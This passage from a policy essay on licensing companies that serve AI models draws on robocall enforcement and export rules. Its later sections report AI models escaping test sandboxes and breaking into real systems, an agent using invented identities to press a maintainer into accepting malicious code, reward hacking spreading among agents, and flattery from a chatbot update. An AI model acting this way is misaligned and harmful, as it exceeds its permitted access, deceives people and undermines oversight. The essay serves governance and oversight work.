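Removal avoids the main weakness of fines, which is that the people who owe them often disappear or have no money. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) reports that the government collected none of the penalties the FCC imposed in 2023. The Justice Department actively pursued two of nine cases that the FCC referred to it between 2018 and late 2023. In 2024 it won a $10 million penalty against a company that had facilitated billions of illegal calls, then suspended payment because the company could not pay. Carriers have a reason to cooperate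 with removals because the FCC can fine or remove any carrier that accepts banned traffic.

Carriers must also help trace illegal calls. An industry group starts with the carrier that delivered the call and works backwards, and each carrier has 24 hours to name the one before it. AI services could adopt a similar process, because a request may pass through several resellers before it reaches the company running the model.

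However, companies can enter the database with little screening. They describe their own precautions, and some have uploaded a tax form or another irrelevant document instead of a plan. The FCC removed the 1,203 companies for leaving out required information, so that figure mostly measures bad paperwork. The FCC also suspects that some people file entries for companies that do not really operate, so that a banned carrier can resume business under one of those names.

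The FCC is therefore considering checks before it publishes a company's entry in the register. One idea is to require a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay on the company's behalf. The bank would vet the company first, and the FCC could later collect from the bank. With these checks, the register would work much more like a licence. An AI authority would probably oversee far fewer companies and could require such checks from the start.

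### Did robocalls fall?

Robocalls have perhaps fallen a little, but it is hard to say how much of that is due to the removals. The usual figures come from YouMail, which sells a call-blocking app. Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* reports YouMail's totals as 52.8 billion robocalls in 2024 and 52.5 billion in 2025. The total for the twelve months to June 2026 was 48.7 billion, which YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) describes as the lowest twelve-month total since November 2022.

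But the timing of the decline does not fit the removals well. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025* (2025) shows that calls had fallen every month since April, well before the mass removals in August. Calls began to rise again after October, and ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one year high in July* (2026) reports just over 4.35 billion in July 2026, about the same as in July 2025, the last month before the mass removals.

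These totals include legal calls, so they could hide a fall in illegal ones. *Ringing in Our Fears 2025* (Murray, Tracy and Mela, 2025), a report for the consumer group US PIRG, found that spam robocalls were at a six-year high. The group's average for 2025 was 2.56 billion a month, according to The Independent. ConsumerAffairs reports 2.13 billion telemarketing and suspected scam calls in July 2026. If both figures count the same kinds of call, that is a drop of about 17%, although it compares one month with an average. Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission rose in the year to September 2025 but, according to the FTC, were still about 48% lower than in 2021. Some of that fall may be because people have given up complaining. YouMail's chief executive told AARP that enforcement had stopped some of the big callers.

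The Congressional Research Service says call volumes often rebound after a crackdown because callers get around it, for example by using new numbers. Many illegal calls also come from abroad. The database does not cover text messages, and automated texts rose from an average of 7.3 billion a month in 2021 to 19.2 billion in December 2023. The mass removals came later, so they could not have caused that rise, but spammers already had another channel.

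An AI authority should expect much the same. Removing an operator from a register can end its business quickly, but its worst customers will look for another host or download the weights.

### Who would refuse to deal with an unlicensed operator?

The robocall sanction works because phone companies need one another to complete calls. But an AI operator like C can answer the pharmacy's question without passing it to any other operator, so other kinds of business would have to enforce a register of AI operators.

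One candidate is the model router, a service that forwards a customer's request to one of several operators, depending on price, speed or availability. It is the closest equivalent to a carrier that accepts calls from another carrier. The table lists the main possibilities.

| Who would check the register | What it would refuse | How an unlicensed operator could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute provider | Renting out chips to serve covered models | Buy its own chips, rent abroad, or say it is doing other work |
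| Payment company | Handling customers' payments | Take bank transfers or cryptocurrency, or offer the service free |
| Model router | Forwarding requests | Sell directly to customers |
| Developer of a closed model | Supplying the model | Serve open-weight models |
| Deployer | Buying the service | Sell to individuals, or to businesses that don't check |

The compute provider, D, has the most power over a small host like C. D knows C's name and could check it against a register in seconds. But D usually does not know which model C runs. The law could therefore require C to declare any covered model, and require D to ask questions about any customer that uses many chips around the clock.

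A 2006 US law already requires banks and card networks to have procedures for blocking payments to illegal gambling websites. A similar rule for unlicensed AI operators would hurt those that sell subscriptions to the public, but not those funded by a foreign government or a criminal group.

Deployers may be the most reliable, at least in regulated fields. Pharmacies, banks and hospitals already answer to inspectors, so a rule requiring them to buy only from licensed operators would be easy to check. It would work like the European rule that importers must verify a foreign provider's paperwork. Together, these businesses could make it hard to run a large unlicensed service openly.

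The authority would also have to decide how quickly a removal takes effect. The FCC's two days might suit an operator that knowingly serves criminals. A hospital that depends on C would need closer to the sixty days China Telecom Americas had, unless the model itself is dangerous.

### Carrying messages and writing them

A phone company does not write what its customers say, and the law generally does not hold it responsible for their words. Federal wiretap law also bars phone companies from randomly listening to calls, except to check the equipment or the quality of service. A safety licence would require C to do roughly what this law forbids phone companies from doing.

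The robocall rules mostly avoid the conflict because they rarely depend on what anyone says. The Congressional Research Service notes that caller ID authentication uses only a call's routing data, so it cannot reveal the call's purpose or whether it is a scam. Carriers look for suspicious patterns, such as one number making a huge number of calls in a short time. C can watch for similar patterns without reading any requests. But a person or another program has to read the text to find out whether the model gave someone instructions for a weapon or lied to the pharmacy's customer.

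Common carriage also protects unpopular speakers, because a carrier must not choose customers by their opinions. Without that protection, a phone company can refuse to carry messages that people want to receive. In 2007 Verizon Wireless refused to carry a text-message programme for Naral, an abortion-rights group, even though the recipients had signed up for it. The company reversed its decision after the refusal became news. In 2018 the FCC ruled that text messaging is not a common-carrier service, largely so that phone companies could keep blocking spam, which conflicted with a duty to serve everyone. Critics objected that companies could use the same freedom to block lawful messages.

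### Combining equal access with a duty to refuse

The rules for voice calls require carriers both to serve the public and to help prevent misuse. A carrier must verify who its customers are and take effective steps to keep them from making illegal calls. Since December 2025 it has also had to block calls from numbers that should never make any, such as a bank's incoming helpline. This blocking conflicts little with the duty to serve the public because the carrier needs to know only the number.

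Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) proposes a similar combination for AI. Companies would first have to offer essential inputs, including access to models, on fair and equal terms, "subject to national security and safety protections". Audits and other oversight would follow, because Brookings argues that nobody can audit a system without access to it. This order is sensible for most models, but for the most dangerous ones the safety exception could remove almost all of the duty to offer access. Brookings does not explain who would decide what the exception covers.

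An operator licence could make this more definite. C would have to accept any customer whose identity it has verified, for any lawful use and at published prices. It could refuse only on grounds the authority had published beforehand, and would have to give the customer a reason and a way to appeal.

The pharmacy would have no trouble under such a rule, and C could not turn away a company just because it competes with C. A security firm that wants help writing attack code is a harder case, because a criminal might send the same request. Equal treatment has traditionally meant treating customers in the same position alike, so C could offer a less restricted service to firms that prove they do authorised defensive work. Anthropic's separate service for selected partners, Mythos 5, worked roughly like this. But the authority should set the test for admission, because otherwise C could exclude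 a rival by calling it unsafe.

AT&T made a similar excuse when it argued that other companies' devices might damage the network. This was true of some devices, but the argument also served AT&T's interests. The FCC eventually replaced AT&T's judgement with a public test that any manufacturer could take. An AI authority would find such a test harder to write, because an engineer can measure whether a device puts too much voltage on a line, while C can only guess from the traffic whether a use is lawful. Also, the more exactly the authority describes what C must refuse, the more it helps people evade the rule. It could publish the categories and keep the detailed tests secret.

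If C is penalised heavily for harmful answers but not for wrongful refusals, it will refuse too much. The FCC protects carriers that block calls by reasonable methods, and requires them to give wrongly blocked callers someone to contact. A licence could include similar rules for refusals, along with a test of whether C answers harmless questions, as the Chinese standard does. A small host with one specialised medical model should probably not have to serve everyone, since common carriage has traditionally applied to businesses that offer their services to the general public.

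The two duties conflict much less over misaligned behaviour. If a model starts deceiving people or misusing its tools, the remedy is to restrict or withdraw it for everyone, which treats all customers alike. Equal access would even help, because C could not fix the fault for its largest customers and leave the pharmacy with the old version. The conflict with privacy remains, since C may have to read the traffic of customers who have done nothing wrong to discover that the model is misbehaving.

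## Writing the licence: who needs one and what it requires

An operator licence needs a trigger, which is a test for whether a company must apply. Existing laws and bills use several triggers, and companies can avoid each one in a different way.

| Trigger | Main attraction | How a company could stay below it |
|---|---|---|
| Model's capability | Closest to the danger itself | Test the model without the tools or long reasoning time that customers will get |
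| Training compute | One number, fixed before the operator receives the model | Serve a smaller model and let it reason for longer |
| Chips controlled | Officials can count them | Rent from several providers or through several companies |
| Tokens served | Measures the operator's actual business | Leave some kinds of token out of the count |
| Users | Easy to understand | Sell to a few businesses, each of which counts as one user |
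| Revenue | Already in the accounts | Give the service away, or bundle it with another product |

Training compute is a poor test of which operators need a licence. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, repeats a list of four ways to get advanced abilities without crossing a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an already trained model, or using more compute when the model answers. The operator controls the last of these. Ansari also estimates that the training compute needed for a given ability falls by roughly a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model that took 10^26 operations with about 10^25 two years later, and a law with a fixed threshold of 10^26 would not cover the newer model.

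Under the newest American licensing rule, in force since 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chips' combined speed. That is about 760 Nvidia H100s, each rated at about 15,800 units. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, says the aim is to stop companies from getting around chip controls by renting computers in third countries.

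An operator licence should copy two features of the rule. The rule adds together "linked data centers" that share work over a network, so a company cannot escape it by spreading its chips over several buildings. It also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after the chips have arrived. Without similar provisions, C could avoid the licence by splitting its service among subsidiaries, or by starting with a harmless model and later loading a covered one. But chips alone are a poor trigger, since the same machines can do work unrelated to serving models.

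### An illustration with tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that a model takes in and produces. Suppose, for illustration, that a home computer produces 50 tokens a second, and that a server with eight data-centre chips produces 5,000 when it handles many customers at once. Running all day, the home computer would produce 4.32 million tokens and the server 432 million.

| Operator | Machines | Tokens per second | Tokens per day at full load |
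|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 1 home computer | 50 | 4.3 million |
| Small host | 20 servers | 100,000 | 8.6 billion |
| Large cloud | 5,000 servers | 25 million | 2.2 trillion |

A threshold of 1 billion tokens a day would exempt the hobbyist and include both companies, while one of 100 billion would include only the cloud company. The gaps between the three are wide enough that each would stay on the same side of both thresholds even if every machine were five times faster than assumed or sat idle two-thirds of the time.

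Anthropic's published limits let customers on its lowest paid tier send 30,000 tokens a minute, and some on the highest tier up to 10 million, according to Ansari. Over a day, those limits come to 43 million and 14.4 billion tokens, so a single large customer could send Anthropic more text than the small host could generate for all its users. The large companies already meter input, output and hidden reasoning tokens separately for billing. A statute should count all three, because otherwise operators will argue about which ones matter.

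However, volume is a poor measure of danger. Someone planning a break-in might need fewer tokens than the hobbyist's machine writes in a day. The best trigger probably combines a list of models with a volume threshold. The authority would test models, with the tools and reasoning time that customers get, and publish a list of the covered ones. Fine-tuned versions would count as covered unless someone showed otherwise. Any company that served a listed model to outsiders would have to register, and the full conditions would apply above a certain number of tokens a day. C could then check the list and its own token count to see which rules applied to it. Companies already serving a listed model would need time to apply, and the chip rule gives existing services 90 days.

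### When one company picks the model and another owns the chips

In the pharmacy example, C chooses the model and D owns the chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four ways companies like D could help a regulator: securing the hardware, recording how much computing each customer uses, verifying what customers say about themselves and their work, and cutting off customers who break the rules.

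They consider record-keeping and closing accounts highly feasible, since cloud companies already do both. They also think D could probably tell from technical data whether a customer is training a large model or serving one at scale, and estimate how much computing the work took. This is more optimistic than Koonin's comparison with a weather forecast, and it depends on methods that providers would still have to develop and protect against evasion. But in 2024 D could not have acted against a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. If the authority ordered D to stop B's medical model, D could only close C's whole account, which would also stop everything else C serves.

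So C should hold the licence, and D should have to identify its large customers, keep records of their usage, check that those serving models at scale are on the register, and cut off a customer when the authority orders it.

Sites that both share model files and run models are harder to classify. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, describe a case from 2022, when a YouTuber fine-tuned a language model on posts from a notoriously hateful message board and uploaded it to Hugging Face. Visitors could download the weights or try the model in a "playground" on the site. The chief executive first suggested leaving the weights up, with more warnings and the playground switched off, but the company eventually blocked access completely. Only the playground would have needed an operator licence, and Hugging Face would have had to hold it because it ran the model, even though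 the YouTuber had chosen the model.

Two companies can also share control. Google offers Anthropic's models through Vertex AI, and Ansari notes that Google adds its own screening of images for child abuse. For the most capable of these models, Google keeps prompts and answers for 60 days, regardless of what Anthropic does. A workable rule would be to license the company that controls the software feeding requests to the weights, in this case Google. A second company that runs some of the filters or reads the traffic would have to join the licence, and the two would file an agreement on who does what, so that neither assumes the other is keeping the logs.

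### What operators can already do

Ansari's September 2026 paper is the broadest survey of the tools a licence could require. It describes twenty mechanisms for monitoring inference, verifying the results and enforcing rules, and rates each on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The evidence is public documentation from Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, mostly as it stood in May 2026. Fifteen mechanisms are rated "currently deployable", but this means only that at least one major company has the underlying technology in commercial use, so an authority might still be unable to rely on them.

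Ansari also rates the twenty mechanisms against twelve kinds of adversary. Thirteen are adequate against a user with few resources. None is adequate against an operator (Ansari's "deployer") with the resources of a state, and only three help at all. Most of the mechanisms run on the operator's own computers, so a dishonest operator can turn them off or falsify the record. The ready tools therefore suit an operator that wants to keep its licence, but the authority needs other ways to catch one that cheats.

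The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater scored seven of the twenty mechanisms for readiness, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.74 with the weighting Ansari chose beforehand and 0.53 without it. Changing one rating would move the weighted figure by about 0.13. Nobody re-rated the analysis of adversaries. Ansari confirmed the companies' features by keyword search, without reading their documents in full. The survey is good evidence that a tool exists but weaker evidence of how well it resists attack, and it does not show whether a host of C's size has the same tools.

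### Checking who the customer is

All four companies in the survey tie requests to an account, but that does not establish who is behind the account. Anthropic, for instance, collects identity documents only in certain circumstances.

American officials tried to go further with companies that rent out computers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that these companies verify the identities of their foreign customers, keep records and report foreigners who train large models. The duty to verify would also have covered their foreign resellers, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* was still a proposal when a public database collected its text in March 2025.

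The current administration has instead imposed many such checks through individual export licences, as Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026), a company receiving certain advanced chips in China must run "rigorous" know-your-customer checks to keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. The rule also requires the applicant to list remote users based in China, Russia and six other places, or owned by companies based there.

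These checks suit a customer that rents hundreds of chips for months, but C may have thousands of customers whose software sends requests worth a fraction of a cent each. Banks handle a similar problem by checking a customer at the start and then looking more closely at unusual transactions. C could verify the pharmacy against a company register when it opens an account and start it on a low rate limit. It would ask for more information if the pharmacy wanted high volume, weaker filters or no logs. The pharmacy's own customers would not have to identify themselves to C. Resellers would have to make the same checks, or anyone C refused could buy from one of them.

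Ansari draws two further lessons from banking. A statute should let the authority set the reporting thresholds, because bank regulators adjust theirs over time. The system has also survived attempts at evasion only because countries built bodies to coordinate it, which took about thirty years.

### Logs, and customers who pay for none

OpenAI normally keeps logs for 30 days to detect abuse, and Google's standard period on Vertex AI is 90 days. OpenAI also lets approved customers choose either zero retention or logs that leave out the content of their requests. A hospital or law firm may have good reasons to want this, but a criminal might want it too.

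A log of requests and answers is more intrusive than D's records of computing. Heim and colleagues can largely set privacy law aside because their proposal concerns a small number of large companies, and laws such as Europe's GDPR mainly protect individuals. C's logs, however, include information about individuals, such as the pharmacy customer's medicines. Ansari compares monitoring individual queries to surveillance of communications, and considers it unsettled whether existing privacy laws would allow enough monitoring for effective enforcement.

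A licence could require C to keep the account, time, model version, token counts, tool calls and filter decisions for perhaps a year, and the text itself, encrypted, for about 30 days. Staff could open the text only after an alarm, a complaint or a court order. If C suspected an incident, it would have to stop deleting the relevant text, because a fault that takes two months to notice would otherwise leave no evidence.

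For customers that need zero retention, C could run its automatic checks while the request is in memory, save only the requests that the checks flag, and discard the rest. The customer could instead hold the log. Google already writes some request logs to a database that the customer owns. This would work for a hospital, which has legal duties to preserve records, but not for an unknown company that could delete everything. The authority could therefore limit both options to verified customers in regulated professions. Even then, C may never be able to reconstruct a fault that its automatic checks missed.

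Storing the logs is cheap. At about four characters per token, the small host in the illustration would write roughly a terabyte of text a month at full load. Even if customers sent ten times as much as they received, the month's total would fit on one large hard drive. The main expenses are protecting the logs and paying people to read what the checks flag, and these are harder for a small host to afford than for a large cloud provider. There is a precedent for making applicants plan this work in advance. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), foreign data centres that wanted pre-approved access to American chips in 2024 had to include a logging and monitoring plan in their security plan.

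### Filters and tools

The condition "the operator must filter outputs" is unclear because the four large companies filter in very different ways. Amazon sells a filter that customers configure. Anthropic enforces its own policy on its servers. OpenAI offers a free checking service that customers have to call themselves. Google lets customers set thresholds for four kinds of harmful content and keeps a few filters fixed. A badly drafted condition would let C comply by offering a filter that no customer used.

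The condition should name the harms, require C to keep the filter on by default, and require tests of the live service, including its answers to harmless questions. At least part of the filter should be separate from the model, so that it still works if B's fine-tuning has weakened the model's own safeguards.

Filters can also block the people who defend against attacks. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* describes a 2026 incident in which an experimental OpenAI model escaped a security test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the evidence with leading commercial models, but safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of malicious commands, so the team used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. OpenMined, a non-profit, promotes its own technology for proving where such data comes from, but a less restricted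 service for proven defenders would have helped too. Operators should approve such teams in advance, because a team under attack cannot wait days for an exemption.

An agent is a model that takes actions by calling tools, for example to search a database or run a program. Operators can restrict it to a list of permitted actions, enforced by software outside the model. The pharmacy's assistant might be allowed to look up a drug interaction but not to change a prescription. Operators can also run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computer on which it can do little damage. All four companies have some version of these controls, but Ansari found that only OpenAI provided a complete sandbox of its own, while the others mostly told customers how to build one. The licence should therefore make C responsible for tools that run on its servers. C cannot sandbox a program on the pharmacy's computer,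 so the licence should require it to pass safe defaults to customers who run tools themselves.

### Proving which model is running

If C has permission to serve one model, the authority needs to know that C has not quietly replaced it with another. The technology is less ready for this condition than for any other. The solution closest to ready is to run the model in a sealed part of the chip that can issue a signed statement of what is running there. Nvidia's recent chips support this, and Google and Amazon sell related services, but none of the four companies offered such proof to people using its models through an API. Ansari expects that to take two or three years. Mathematical proofs that a given model produced a given answer exist for small models, but for the largest ones they would require far too much computing.

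In this group, Ansari gives the highest rating to the digital signature that Anthropic and Google attach to some reasoning and tool calls. Ansari thinks it would work against all but the most capable dishonest operators. That assessment seems too generous for a licence, because the company that serves the model also holds the signing key. If C held the key, it could sign the output of any model. The signature mainly protects C against customers who tamper with the record.

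For now, a licence could rely on a checksum, a short code computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, the code changes. C would register a checksum for each set of weights it serves, including compressed versions, and inspectors would compare it with the checksum of the file on the servers. Because C might store the registered file but run another, inspectors could also send test questions to both the public service and a reference copy of the model and compare the answers. The statute could let the authority require signed proof from the chip once several suppliers offer it at a reasonable cost.

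### Incident reports and the off switch

Ansari takes two lessons from aviation. People report more if a report doesn't automatically expose them to liability, and the body that investigates accidents should be separate from both the airlines and their regulator. Another useful practice comes from drug regulators, who run the reporting systems for side effects themselves so that reports don't depend on the manufacturer passing them on.

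For AI, C should report a serious incident to the authority and the developer at the same time, leaving out customers' personal details. The authority should then warn every other operator serving the same weights. Otherwise twenty hosts might each have to discover the same fault on their own. A prompt, honest report could protect C from a fine for the incident, but not from a fine for hiding earlier ones. Customers such as the pharmacy should also be able to report directly to the authority, because C may not notice a problem or may prefer to ignore it.

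The large companies already have procedures for slowing, suspending and closing accounts, and for retiring old models, but a written procedure doesn't prove that a shutdown will work. The licence should require regular drills in which C turns off a covered model for some test accounts, records how long it takes, and then restores either that model or an earlier version. A drill might reveal that only one engineer has the password, or that a copy is still running in another region.

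### Inspection and sanctions

Inspectors need evidence from outside C's control, and D has some. If C reports serving 1 billion tokens a day but D's records show enough busy servers for 8 billion, C should have to explain the difference. C could hide the difference by renting from several providers, so Heim and colleagues recommend combining the providers' records in a standard form. They also suggest spot checks for less risky work and continuous monitoring for the riskiest. Inspectors should also sometimes open an account under a business name to check what C sells to customers it doesn't know.

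The authority also needs responses short of closing the company. Heim and colleagues mention stopping a single piece of work, reducing a customer's computing power and imposing fines. For an operator, the steps could look like this:

| Failing | First response | If it continues or is serious |
|---|---|---|
| Late reports or gaps in the logs | A deadline to correct them | A fine |
| Filters or identity checks that fail a test | No new customers for covered models until C passes | Suspension of the affected service |
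| A dangerous fault in one model | Restriction or suspension of that model | Withdrawal from every licensed operator |
| False logs, or a different model from the one declared | Suspension of the licence | Revocation, and a ban on the managers running another operator |

The last row is the most severe because the other conditions depend so heavily on C's honesty. Restrictions on new customers should be used more often, because they cost C money immediately but don't harm anyone who already relies on C.

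### Revoking a licence without cutting off a hospital

If C has been dishonest but the model is sound, a hospital can keep the model and change the operator. The same weights will run on another company's servers, or on the same servers in D's data centre if another licensed operator takes them over. The rest of C's serving stack has to move too, so C should keep an up-to-date package of its settings, filters and compressed weights. It should also name a substitute operator in its application and set aside enough money for several weeks of transition. Finally, it should keep a list of customers whose failure could endanger people, and test the transfer with some of them.

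American export rules offer a precedent for protecting existing users. When BIS clarified in May 2026 that certain chips needed a licence, it said that genuine data centre operators could keep using the chips they already had until further notice. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reports that this also covered servicing. BIS was being lenient towards companies that had otherwise followed the rules. If an operator has broken them, the authority would have to supervise the service during the transition, perhaps by appointing an outside manager.

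If the model itself is dangerous, a transfer would not remove the danger. The hospital may then have to stop using the model within hours, so it needs a fallback it has already tried, such as an older model or a procedure staff can follow without AI. Sometimes a partial restriction is enough. If the fault lies in how the model uses tools, C could turn the tools off and let doctors keep using the model to summarise notes. A hospital that relies on a closed model with only one operator needs a fallback in every case, and should arrange it before signing the contract.

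### What developers owe the companies that host their models

C can't meet these conditions well if it knows little about the model. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card, a page describing the model. Only 376 cards included safety-specific fields, and only 106 models came with an acceptable-use policy. The more popular models among them were no better documented than the rest.

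Even the figure of 376 makes developers look better than they should, because many cards warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing how it was tested or when its safeguards fail. The cards also rarely identify which other models influenced it, for instance by generating some of its training data. About 61% of the models had permissive open-source licences, which leave little legal room to restrict use. The law does not always require developers to supply the missing information. OpenMined explains, for example, that the EU exempts developers of smaller open models from having to give documentation to companies that build on those models.

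For a covered model, the developer should give hosts the checksum of the weights, the name of the model it started from and a description of what it changed. Hosts also need the safety tests and their settings, the known hazards, and a safe configuration for tools. If the developer later finds a serious flaw, it should tell hosts what to do until it has a corrected version. In the pharmacy example, B would have to pass on A's warnings and add its own test results, because its fine-tuning may have changed the results.

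If the developer is out of reach, C should not be shut out of the market, as it can be in China. C could test the model, alone or with other hosts, to fill the gaps in its information. It would have to say what it could not find out, and the authority could restrict the model's tools or refuse permission if the unknowns were too serious. The developer of an open-weight model also has no list of the companies running it and so cannot warn them individually, but the authority's register of operators would provide one.

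## Whether operators can detect misaligned behaviour

Most of these licence conditions work best when a person is at fault, such as a fraudulent customer or a careless engineer. Misaligned behaviour is harder to catch because nobody asked for it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026), a government body that tests advanced models, describes alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given".

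Suppose the pharmacy's assistant begins telling customers that it has checked a database of drug interactions when it has not. Training by A or B may have left this tendency in the weights. C's serving stack may have caused it, for example because compressing the weights made the model worse at calling the database. Or the model may behave well alone and make the false claim only when it works with other agents, tools and users, perhaps because it copies another agent that skips the same check. The customer gets the same false answer in all three cases, but a different company has to fix the cause in each.

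The best way to tell these causes apart is to change one at a time and keep the rest the same. Researchers and companies have done this with weights, serving stacks and the information a model has about its task, though seldom with licensing in mind.

### The same task with different weights

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during security exercises. The instructions told each model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. When Anthropic first described three of the incidents in July, it called them closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything they could reach was part of a simulation. By September it thought the models had reasoned their way to that conclusion against the evidence and had also been reckless. Having first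 blamed mainly the set-up of the exercise, Anthropic now attributed a good part of the problem to the models' weights.

Anthropic also rebuilt part of the situation and tested different models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two later models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Because the set-up was the same, the difference must come mostly from the weights. It is less certain that the later models are safer in real use. They did harm only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true this time.

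*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) mentions similar incidents at two other developers. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 altered an outside company's systems after a testing contractor mistakenly gave it internet access. Customers had been using the model for nearly four weeks when Meta disclosed the incident. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got out of its test environment but did not break into anyone else's systems. Kimi K3 is the more relevant case for an operator licence, because companies like C can serve it without having helped train it.

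A fault in the weights can also be mild but affect a great many people. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that results from the usual tests and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. OpenAI, which was both developer and operator, recognised the problem once the new version was in public use and began restoring the old one three days after release.

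### The same weights with a different operator

Gao, Liang and Guestrin's *Model Equality Testing* (2024) checked whether hosting services delivered the models they advertised. The method sends the same prompts many times to a service and to a reference copy of the weights, then tests statistically whether the two sets of answers could come from the same model. With about ten answers per prompt, the test typically caught distortions such as compression around three-quarters of the time. In the summer of 2024 the researchers tried it on 31 services offering four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed measurably from those of the published weights.

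This is good evidence that operators alter models' behaviour and that inspectors could detect it, but the test does not show why the answers differ or whether the difference is dangerous.

Moonshot made a more practical comparison in 2025 using an earlier model, Kimi K2. It sent identical requests to its own service and to other hosts and compared how the model called tools. On some hosts the model called tools much less often than on Moonshot's service, and on others it wrote calls that did not fit the required format. Moonshot competes with these hosts, but it published the test so that others could repeat it. If the pharmacy's model skips the database and answers from memory, it might look dishonest when the real cause is C's software.

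An operator can miss such faults even in its own model. In August and September 2025, three faults on Anthropic's servers made Claude's answers worse. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected less than 1% of requests to one model at first, but 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) acknowledges that the company's evaluations did not show the problems users were reporting. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine. A licence that lets staff open stored text after a complaint would help with the access problem.

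These three examples mostly concern poor quality. The clearest case of a serving stack causing harmful conduct is from July 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on X. xAI blamed code outside the language model, saying the code had been active for about 16 hours and had made Grok echo users' extremist posts. It said it had removed the code. The explanation is plausible because a few sentences in a system prompt can change a chatbot's tone completely, though xAI had just launched a new model and so had an interest in blaming something else.

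The operator could repair all of these faults, so an operator licence works best here. C can compare its service with a reference copy before each change, test it again afterwards, and restore the old settings if the answers get worse.

### The same model in a different situation

Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026) reports 17 experiments, registered in advance, on reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task by cheating. The experiments used six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat helped little, and agents that had started cheating continued to do so on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

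When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often. The weights were the same in both versions, so the harm depended partly on the information the model had. The weights also contributed, since the model almost never questioned its assumption.

A test with clear instructions could miss a fault like this. Teams of agents make the problem harder, because one agent may act on another's mistake, and C could easily overlook this if it judged each agent's requests separately. C could do better if all the agents ran on its servers and it knew which belonged together. A licence could require deployers to put a shared label on requests from the same team, which would cost them little. But the pharmacy might use one agent from C and another from a different operator, and neither operator would see the whole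 exchange. In any case, the pharmacy writes the agents' instructions and decides what they can reach, so it usually has to make any corrections.

### AISI's incident with Mythos 5

The best-documented case of misaligned behaviour involved all three causes. In July 2026 AISI was measuring how well AI agents could break into a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one challenge with seven models. In ten of those runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet. Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

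Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine bad runs out of 43 (21%) with Mythos 5 and one out of 35 (about 3%) with GPT-5.6 Sol. The numbers are small, but the difference suggests that the weights mattered. The set-up also contributed. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and in some runs faulty instructions made the agent think it had no permitted way to reach the answer. Yet Mythos 5 also overstepped in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. One agent also left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used.

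Mythos 5's weights are closed, so Anthropic was presumably serving the model, and an operator licence would have applied to Anthropic. AISI wrote the task and ran the agents' tools on its own machines, which made it a deployer in the sense used here.

AISI, not Anthropic, raised the alarm. The behaviour began on 25 July, and three days later, on the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. The team running the test began reading the agent's records within minutes, and AISI had stopped every run within an hour. AISI had general network monitoring but nothing built to watch the agents as they worked. Outsiders had also become suspicious. A member of the public had opened the code in an isolated environment, and the maintainer had refused it without needing to see the model's reasoning.

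### What the replays found

Both organisations later replayed the worst run without real internet access, changing what the model knew to see what it did next. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's version. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their own work, and the researchers edited one of these summaries from just before the attack on the software project. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer.

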